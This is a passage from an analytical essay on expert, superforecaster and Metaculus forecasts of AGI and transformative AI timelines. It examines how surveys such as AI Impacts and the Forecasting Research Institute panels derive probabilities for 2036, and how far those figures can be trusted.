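Karger and colleagues asked economists how AI would affect growth, while the research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when machines could do all human work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, one wording produced a probability of about 30% by 2036 and another produced about 9%, although the two describe nearly the same event.

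### How AI Impacts asks and averages

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited authors from two machine learning conferences to their 2022 survey, and 738 took part. In 2023 they added three conferences and a journal and invited about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 responded (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

In 2023, 1,714 people forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to beat people on quality and cost at every task. A separate group of 774 forecast the full automation of labor, which requires machines to do so in every occupation. Both definitions cover what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

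AI Impacts also randomly assigns respondents to one of two answer formats. Half give the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and within 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation.

Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs. They then average the curves:

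P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

F₁(t) is the probability of arrival by year t on the first respondent's curve, and N is the number of respondents. The average can be a probability that no respondent gave. For example, if one respondent in ten is certain of arrival by 2036 and the other nine are certain it will come later, the average is 10%.

### Two answers for 2036

In 2023 this method gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so the probability of full automation by 2036 was about 9%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024) gives another point on the HLMI curve, 20% by 2031. A straight line from that point to 50% in 2047 gives about 29% by 2036, and the curve is probably slightly higher there.

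Without the years that have since passed, the figures as of late 2026 are roughly 23% for HLMI and 7% for full automation.

Adamczewski also published the raw answers, which show how much both figures depend on the format and on averaging. The last column of the table gives values interpolated between the median answers in each group.

| Question | Format | Median answers in 2023 | Implied for 2036 |
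|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | years for set probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years | about 30% |
| HLMI | probabilities for set years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years | about 16% |
| Full automation | years for set probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years | well under 10% |
| Full automation | probabilities for set years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years | under 1% |

The typical respondent to the full-automation question put the probability of full automation by 2036 far below 10%. A minority who gave high probabilities raised the average. Among respondents who gave probabilities for set years, at least 85% put the chance of full automation within ten years at 10% or less.

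Adamczewski preferred to pool the answers to both questions with equal weight and take the median probability for each year. This gives a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. The chance by 2036 is probably a little under 10%, since a straight line from zero in 2023 to 20% in 2048 gives about 10%, and median curves tend to rise slowly at first. But the simple average of the two published curves gives about 20% by 2036. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was the better choice and called the mean reasonable. Using the median also pushes back the early dates for full automation, which may be why 80,000 Hours gives 2079 for a 20% chance, while the averaged curve reaches 20% in 2051.

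The choice of curve matters much less. A gamma distribution can match two of a respondent's points exactly but not always the third, and Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. One respondent gave a 90% chance by a certain year, but the value on the fitted curve was 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that passed through all three points, though, the averages hardly changed.

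### Four surveys since 2016

| Answers collected | Responses | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Karnofsky's 20% comes from the 2016 survey. Over the next six years, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed. (AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date as 2059.) Then ChatGPT came out, and between the summer of 2022 and October 2023 the date moved 13 years earlier.

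AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, about 10% of 19,874 invitations received a reply, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

The medians alone don't give a probability for 2036. If both curves kept their 2023 shape but shrank towards the present, HLMI would have about a 35% chance by 2036 and full automation between 10% and 11%. Excluding 2025 and 2026 lowers these to about 30% and 9%. The estimate for full automation is too rough to tell whether its probability is above or below ten percent.

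A looser definition gives much earlier dates. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026 about AGI, defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such AI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Just over half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is weak evidence about 2036, because the sample is small and the question asks for a date without a probability. At least a fifth of these researchers must mean something much weaker by AGI than AI Impacts means by HLMI, since hardly anyone could think that machines already do every human job better and more cheaply.

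### Why the two questions get different dates

Surveyed researchers expected the automation of all occupations decades later than the automation of all tasks, although occupations consist of tasks and the definitions give no reason for the delay. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Grace and colleagues found it surprising and did not know what caused it.

The answer format can't explain the gap between the two questions, because each question was asked in both formats and the table of raw answers shows a wide gap within each format. Format does have a large effect. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

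The difference might also come from an instruction that only the HLMI group saw, to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The risk of a war or a ban on AI could therefore lower the full-automation forecast without affecting the HLMI forecast. For this to explain the whole difference in 2036, the respondents would have to expect about a 70% chance that a disruption prevents full automation within 13 years. That is very hard to believe of people who had just forecast the automation of particular jobs.

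Those earlier questions about jobs are a more plausible cause. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and say when machines could do it. The full-automation group therefore probably took "all occupations" to include the hardest one they could imagine, whereas respondents asked about "every task" may have pictured a generally capable machine and forgotten the exceptions.

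Careless answering probably adds to the confusion. Some respondents entered such absurdly large numbers that the mean number of years until a 10% chance of full automation was about 508,000. Opinion was also polarised, with one cluster of respondents near 0% for full automation by 2100 and another near 100%. But random carelessness would not put full automation later in all four surveys.

Since 2022, the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation have moved closely together. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for a 50% chance fell from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation, about 35% in each case. In the next survey, the waits fell by a further 25% and 20%, respectively. Respondents seem to adjust both forecasts by about the same proportion in response to the same news, while the wording of the question sets the level they start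 from. The direction of change therefore deserves more trust than the dates, although between 2016 and 2022 the wait for full automation grew while the wait for HLMI shrank.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extending that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because full automation depends on the slowest areas, which will take longer than the typical one.

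### Selection and forecasting skill

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts don't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace replied that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", that the organisers paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but its results implied a rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

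Her defence deals mostly with the survey's questions on human extinction, where the suspected bias is that worried people are more willing to respond. One of her comparisons concerns dates. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, so this bias makes the forecast slightly too late.

The choice of whom to invite may bias the results in the same direction. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the relevant conferences. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased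 systems but have a stake in the success of AI, so including more of them would not necessarily make the survey more accurate.

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill. Their record on nearer milestones is mixed. The 2022 respondents put AI that writes simple Python code several years too late. But respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 milestones in the 2016 survey, so researchers in 2016 may have been too optimistic about many individual tasks, even though they expected HLMI later than the 2023 respondents did. AI Impacts also does not follow the same people from one survey to the next, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute does in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

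Grace argues that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to run the survey. But she also warns against treating the numbers as more than rough estimates, so they can't support a distinction between 9% and 11%.

### Full automation as a forecast below ten percent

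A sceptic could still defend the low figure. The respondents who gave it had just considered specific jobs, and most of them gave probabilities far below ten percent. Writers who cite the survey also tend to ignore their answers. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the full automation date. Anyone who quotes the survey in support of a probability above ten percent should explain why the question about full automation doesn't count.

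But the full-automation answer isn't a credible forecast that puts transformative AI below ten percent, however we read it. If the respondents meant it literally, they were forecasting when machines could take over the last occupation. Karnofsky's definition requires much less, such as AI that can do the work behind most full-time jobs at a similar cost to a person. Someone who thinks surgeons' or plumbers' work will be hard to automate could consistently give full automation a 2% chance by 2036 and transformative AI a 20% chance.

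If instead the low figure comes from the order and wording of the questions, the respondents have no settled view for the survey to report. Adamczewski allows that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" for this reason, though he thinks pooling the answers is still useful. The same instability makes the 30% figure for HLMI less reliable. Because HLMI is more demanding than transformative AI, 30% would be a conservative estimate for transformative AI if the respondents held it firmly, but different questions might well have produced a much lower figure.

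The evidence favours the second reading for the dates, because the differences between the two definitions cannot justify a gap of 56 years or more. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people both questions, showing them the contradiction and letting them revise their answers. If respondents then kept their probability of full automation by 2036 below ten percent and lowered their probability of HLMI to match, the sceptic would have a much better case.

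## Superforecasters and expert panels

Few of the AI experts whom AI Impacts surveys have shown that they can forecast well. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, at least on questions that resolve within about a year, but most of them are not AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid AI experts and superforecasters to debate each other in a tournament. The superforecasters' answers put AGI by 2036 below ten percent. In 2026 a panel run by the same institute gave much higher probabilities.

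### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Its 59 questions, many with several deadlines, covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of argument. Finally, everyone saw what other groups had written and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

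Questions about 2100 will resolve too late for accuracy prizes to be practical, so the organisers promised those prizes only for questions about 2024 and 2030. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. For longer-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that will not resolve for decades, but it rewards them just as much for correctly predicting a mistake that everyone shares.

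The arguments changed few minds. On the two main questions about AI dates, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by about 40%, while the AI experts' estimates moved further apart. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had substantially changed the other's views on the risks themselves. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs because nobody would soon prove them wrong.

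Clancy treats the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe as the best available, but far fewer people forecast AI dates. Five AI experts and at most 32 superforecasters answered the main question about AGI.

### Deriving a figure for 2036

That question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists, so it is partly a forecast of what Bostrom would say. Another question asked for the date of "advanced AI", meaning a single system that passes four tests. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

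After the tournament, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey, without prizes or discussion. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that causes a comparably profound transformation, which is close to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. The institute also asked about world output growing by more than 15% in a single year.

Hadshar published the medians, but none of them is for 2036. The figures for that year in the table are derived.

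| Event | Superforecasters | Derived for 2036 | AI experts | Derived for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 (27–32 people) | about 7% | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050 (5 people) | about 22% |
| "Advanced AI" | 5% by 2035, 50% by 2060 (32–34 people) | about 7% | 5% by 2029, 50% by 2046 (9 people) | about 25% |
| AGI, follow-up survey | 13% by 2070 (78 people) | about 4% | 20% by 2070 (23 people) | about 6% |
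| Growth above 15% | 3.8% by 2070 (78 people) | under 4% | 15% by 2070 (23 people) | about 5% |

The first row assumes a constant hazard between 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' probability of no AGI falls from 99% to 79.5% over those 20 years, which implies a hazard of about 1.1% a year. At that rate, the probability of AGI reaches about 7% by the end of 2036. If the hazard instead climbs steadily from its very low level before 2030, the probability is about 3.5%, so 7% is towards the high end.

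For advanced AI, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The lower end of that interval implies a 5% chance by 2035, and one more year adds one or two percentage points, making it about 6% or 7% by 2036. The growth forecast was 3.8% by 2070, so the figure for 2036 must be lower. It would be about 1% if the chance were the same each year.

Removing the years up to 2026 hardly changes the superforecasters' figures, because they gave those years almost no probability. The AI experts' 22% drops to about 18%. The wider group of 12 to 15 experts from all fields gave AGI 3% by 2030 and 45.5% by 2050, which also comes to about 18% by 2036. So on the tournament's questions, the superforecasters were below ten percent and the experts were above it. In the follow-up survey, both groups were below ten percent.

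The superforecasters' answers are not very consistent, so small differences between them mean very little. They gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050 when Bostrom was the judge, but only 13% by 2070 in the follow-up. That might reflect the different definitions or the larger sample. But in the same follow-up they gave growth above 15% a 3.8% chance by 2070 and only 3% by 2100, which is inconsistent. About 26% of them thought AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by 2072.

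### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 forecasts the questions called for had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. Four of these outcomes concern AI. Language models scored much higher than expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

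| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone should lead someone who had trusted the two groups equally to favour the experts by nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes would greatly overstate the case for the experts, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. The superforecasters' spending forecasts, which Hadshar put into Cotra's model, were also far too low.

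Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The superforecasters were generally suspicious of rapid technological change, which helped their forecasts on hydrogen but hurt them on AI.

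Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the medians still did not clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

The tournament adds to the evidence that skilled forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU that turned out to be too low. Their predictions were too low again in a follow-up for 2023. AI experts were even further off in those contests, so the tournament doesn't show that experts are generally better at forecasting AI progress.

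This record covers benchmarks, and a model can do well on a benchmark without being close to AGI. The institute also found no relation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accuracy in forecasting MATH results is therefore weak evidence that someone knows when AGI will arrive. The question about Bostrom resolves in 2030, and the medium-range forecasts have no direct test until then.

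### Who was in the room

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, as saying that the debate on AI had been shallow. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. The organisers asked people to spread their attention over at least 15 questions, but he would have preferred to concentrate on a few decisive ones. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same hype as before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

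The timing may have affected the forecasts too. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the follow-up survey ran both before and after the release. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4 had come out, most of them kept their forecasts. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, concluded that the disagreement was real and that neither bad incentives nor stupidity explained it.

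The experts were not a neutral sample either. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The teams' written arguments for early dates cited Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts, so the higher figures are not fully independent evidence for early dates.

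### The panel of 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of a standing group of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They also gave a date, assuming this happens.

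The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Multiplying the medians of 80% and 25% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give 90%, 80% and 20% for AGI before 2100 and, respectively, 25%, 10% and 60% for AGI by 2039 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are again 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panelists' overall probabilities of AGI by 2039 are 22.5%, 8% and 12%, with a median of 12%. The multiplication is exact if panelists who are more confident that AGI will come also expect it sooner. That pattern is plausible, but the published medians are not enough to confirm it.

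In the institute's summary of the survey, the figure closest to 2036 is for 2039. If 20% by 2039 is right and the probability rises evenly from 2026, it reaches about 15% by 2036. For the 2036 figure to be below ten percent, more than half of the 20 points would have to come in the last three years, at over three points a year. That would be strange, because the panel's medians imply a rise of less than two points a year between 2039 and 2050. However, if the true figure for 2039 is closer to 12%, an even rise gives about 9% by 2036. The panel's forecast for 2036 is therefore probably above ten percent, but the survey doesn't rule out a lower figure.

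Another question in the same survey, closer to Karnofsky's definition, was how AI's impact in 2040 would compare with that of past technologies on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35% for a change at least as large as agriculture. Superforecasters gave a total of 31.5%. A few very high answers can raise these averages, and people may disagree about what counts as level 9. Still, for the probability before 2036 to be below ten percent, more than two thirds of either total would have to fall between 2036 and 2040.

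The superforecasters had also raised their forecasts since the panel first answered this question in the summer of 2025. Among people who took both surveys, the superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

Both groups again look too cautious on one nearer-term question. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

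### Asking panelists about other panelists

The panel's first survey, in 2025, included the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that the institute later showed to economists. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match to reality. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen.

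Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. If someone asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted, the sensible answer would be close to 0 or 100%, however likely the eruption is. Bouchard also thought the slow scenario assumed so much progress that it would raise respondents' answers. One of the panel's researchers replied that some people had said the opposite, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

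The pseudonymous writer titotal showed how far a panelist's probability of rapid progress can differ from her probability that the panel will call progress rapid. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to call progress rapid with 90% probability if it is and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will call it rapid is then 36%. The share of votes she predicts differs from both. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and he probably wasn't the only one.

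The institute corrected the white paper and its launch post, which now report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended asking about the panel's judgment, saying it gives the institute something to score in 2030. He also said the error did little harm to the main findings, each of which had other evidence. That is fair, but the 23% is a predicted share of panelists, so citing it as a probability would be a mistake.

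The 2026 AGI question has a milder form of this problem. It is about the probability of an event, so the volcano example does not apply, but the event is panelists agreeing that AGI has arrived. They might declare it too early or refuse to recognise it for years. Because the definition covers every non-physical occupation, slow recognition seems the more likely error, in which case the panel's figures are slightly too low for the arrival of AGI itself.

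### Whether the low forecasts of 2022 still stand

In 2022 the superforecasters' figures were a credible forecast below ten percent. They came from people with good forecasting records who had debated for months, and the institute published the questions and the reasoning. The figures had inconsistencies, but no plausible correction would have raised the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2036 close to the experts' 22%.

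Raising the estimate from 7% to 10% now takes much less evidence, which need only be about one and a half times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Benchmark progress that the superforecasters considered very improbable surely meets that standard, unless benchmarks have almost nothing to do with AGI. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel also gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2047, while the 2022 figures imply about 18% by that year. The questions differ, and the forecasters may too, but a sceptic can no longer cite superforecasters as a group in support of a figure like 7%.

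The growth forecast has held up better. None of the tournament questions resolved so far tests whether very capable AI would make the world economy grow by 15% in a year, and the superforecasters doubted that it would even if AGI came. Their probability of under 4% for such growth by 2036 remains credible, for the same reasons that the growth economists' low figures do.

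## Metaculus and independent forecasting teams

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and revise it until the question closes. The combined forecast therefore keeps changing with the news, unlike the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters debated for a few months. In late October 2026, Metaculus gave the "first general AI system" a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036. But the site's definition doesn't require AI to change the economy, and the probabilities for some questions about growth and jobs are much lower.

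### How many forecasts become one curve

For Metaculus questions about dates, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible years using a tool that combines up to five bell-shaped curves. Forecasters can also leave some probability beyond the last date on the scale. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. For example, if three people give a yes-or-no event 80%, 60% and 20%, the unweighted median is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but they can shift averages like those AI Impacts publishes.

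Metaculus displays a median date and two quartiles, the dates by which the combined forecast reaches 25% and 75%. Its cumulative curve shows the probability by the end of 2036 directly, but anyone who has only the median and quartiles must interpolate. In June 2026, for instance, the forecast gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by February 2033 and a 75% chance by June 2041. A straight line between those points gives about 62% by the end of 2036.

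### What counts as general AI on Metaculus

The two Metaculus questions that get most of the attention each require a single system to pass four tests. For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must score 90% on sentences whose ambiguous pronouns take common sense to interpret, and match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. An older version of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, did not include the word "weakly".

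The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder. The Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. A blog post stored by Longterm Wiki lists the other three tests. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or the equivalent. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt.

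These criteria are both too strict and too lax, as 80,000 Hours points out. AI could do remote jobs or help with research before any robot can build the car. But a system could also pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because it couldn't work independently for long periods or come up with new scientific ideas. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, though only seven people had traded.

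### Dates that move both ways

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI, 25% by | Weakly general AI, 50% by | General AI, 25% by | General AI, 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | – | 2028 | – | 2040 |
| 2025 (August for weakly general, February for general) | January 2026 | April 2027 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 | March 2029 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | March 2028 | November 2030 |

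In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put general AI about 50 years away. By February 2025 the median was April 2030, but within a year it had moved later, to 2033. In July 2026 the medians were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. By 26 October, the median had moved 11 months earlier for weakly general AI and 23 months earlier for general AI.

The lower quartile for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, had already passed when the site displayed it. Some forecasts may have been out of date, or some forecasters may have thought a qualifying system already existed. A past date can be correct because the question resolves to the date a system met the criteria, even if the site's administrators confirm it later.

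These swings of two or three years hardly affect whether the probability is above ten percent. By interpolation, the February 2025 forecast gave general AI about a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. That chance was 62% in June 2026 and a little over 75% in October. A sceptic would have to reject the forecast altogether or argue that it concerns the wrong event.

### The crowd's record and incentives

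A critic called Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI "near chance" after finding an average Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions. Metaculus staff then checked all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found an average of 0.207. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. When the staff simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

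That is good evidence that the forecasters were not just guessing, but it does not show that their forecasts were very informative. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 29% or a 71% chance would also score about 0.207. Across all subjects, the Community Prediction scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The staff suspect that AI questions are harder than most.

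Forecasts of numbers and dates did better. The staff scored 88 of these with a measure that averages the Brier scores for every possible cut-off, such as "before 2030" or "before 2031". The crowd scored 0.096, while spreading probability evenly over the permitted range scored 0.172. That baseline is easy to beat, because question writers often include values in the range that nobody expects. The questions covered company funding and legislation as well as AI's abilities, and none had run for ten years because Metaculus was too new. The staff acknowledge that a good record across all the questions does not guarantee accuracy on any one.

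Forecasters on the site choose their own questions, and 80,000 Hours thinks those who forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI. A comparison from October 2022 supports this. Hadshar lists the Metaculus median for general AI on the 31st as 2040. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 for "advanced AI", which was defined by much the same tests, with a video game in place of the model car. So the Metaculus crowd expected a slightly harder event 20 years sooner. The gap doesn't show which group was biased, and the superforecasters went on to underestimate progress on several AI benchmarks.

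The incentives may also favour early dates. Metaculus forecasters compete for leaderboard places, and for prizes in some tournaments, but don't stake money. The two questions about general AI stay open until about 2200, and forecasters are scored only when a question resolves. Someone who expects general AI in 2028 could soon see a result, but someone who expects it in 2070 has little reason to take part or to keep a forecast current. If such people stay away, the median moves earlier. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would have to be enormous for correcting it to bring the 75% figure below ten percent.

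### Samotsvety's forecast of January 2023

A small team avoids some of these problems because its members have known records and discuss the question together. Eight members of Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). Epoch AI's staff rated Samotsvety's forecast highest among the judgment-based forecasts. Epoch's fitted curve is slightly lower for 2030 and 2050.

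Samotsvety's definition required AI to pass a Turing test against a person with better general knowledge than 95% of the population, who could also consult experts. At least half the judges had to rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Unlike the Metaculus definition, it did not involve a robot, so 80,000 Hours is mistaken in treating the two as the same. Samotsvety noted that judges might still identify an AI as a machine long after it had become very valuable, and told members to follow the spirit of the definition.

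Individual forecasts of AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, and the dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060. Interpolation gives about 29% by 2036 for the two most cautious members and about 41% for the average. On average, members gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. If AGI has not arrived by then and there is no other new evidence, the average forecast for the next ten years becomes about 34%.

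The team's previous public estimate, from a September 2022 poll of its members, was a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years (Samotsvety 2022). Four months later, its estimate for the same deadline was about 50%, although it described the earlier numbers as only "a bit lower". The team attributed the change to more time for thought, experience with the latest AI systems, and new commercial interest, such as Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. Some members still gave substantial weight to Davidson's semi-informative priors, but the team now relied more on imagining AI progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan. It thought AGI would be roughly 20% more likely by 2030 if China neither blockaded nor invaded the island.

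Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. The team also warned that members who considered AI important might have been more likely to take part. Most of the eight forecasters had studied the same report on the dangers of power-seeking AI, so their answers are not independent. Eli Lifland, one of the team's leaders, later helped produce a forecast that gave "superhuman coders" about a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. That forecast is one member's later work on a different event, so it is not an update to the team's 31%.

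### Growth, jobs and transformation

Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) covers an event closer to Karnofsky's. An automatically generated summary on Longterm Wiki describes the event as AI that speeds up scientific and technological progress by decades. In November 2025, the question's 161 forecasters put the chance at 25% by June 2030 and 50% by November 2039, which implies about 42% by the end of 2036. That is far below the current figure for general AI, but about four times Karnofsky's minimum.

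Metaculus' forecasts of explosive growth contradict each other. *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) concerns the first year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak. In October 2025, its 114 forecasters gave a 25% chance that this would happen by December 2035 and a 50% chance by January 2055. *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* concerns the economist's bet that no such year would occur before 2043. In December 2024, 37 forecasters gave him an 84.4% chance of winning, which leaves a 15.6% chance of explosive growth before 2043.

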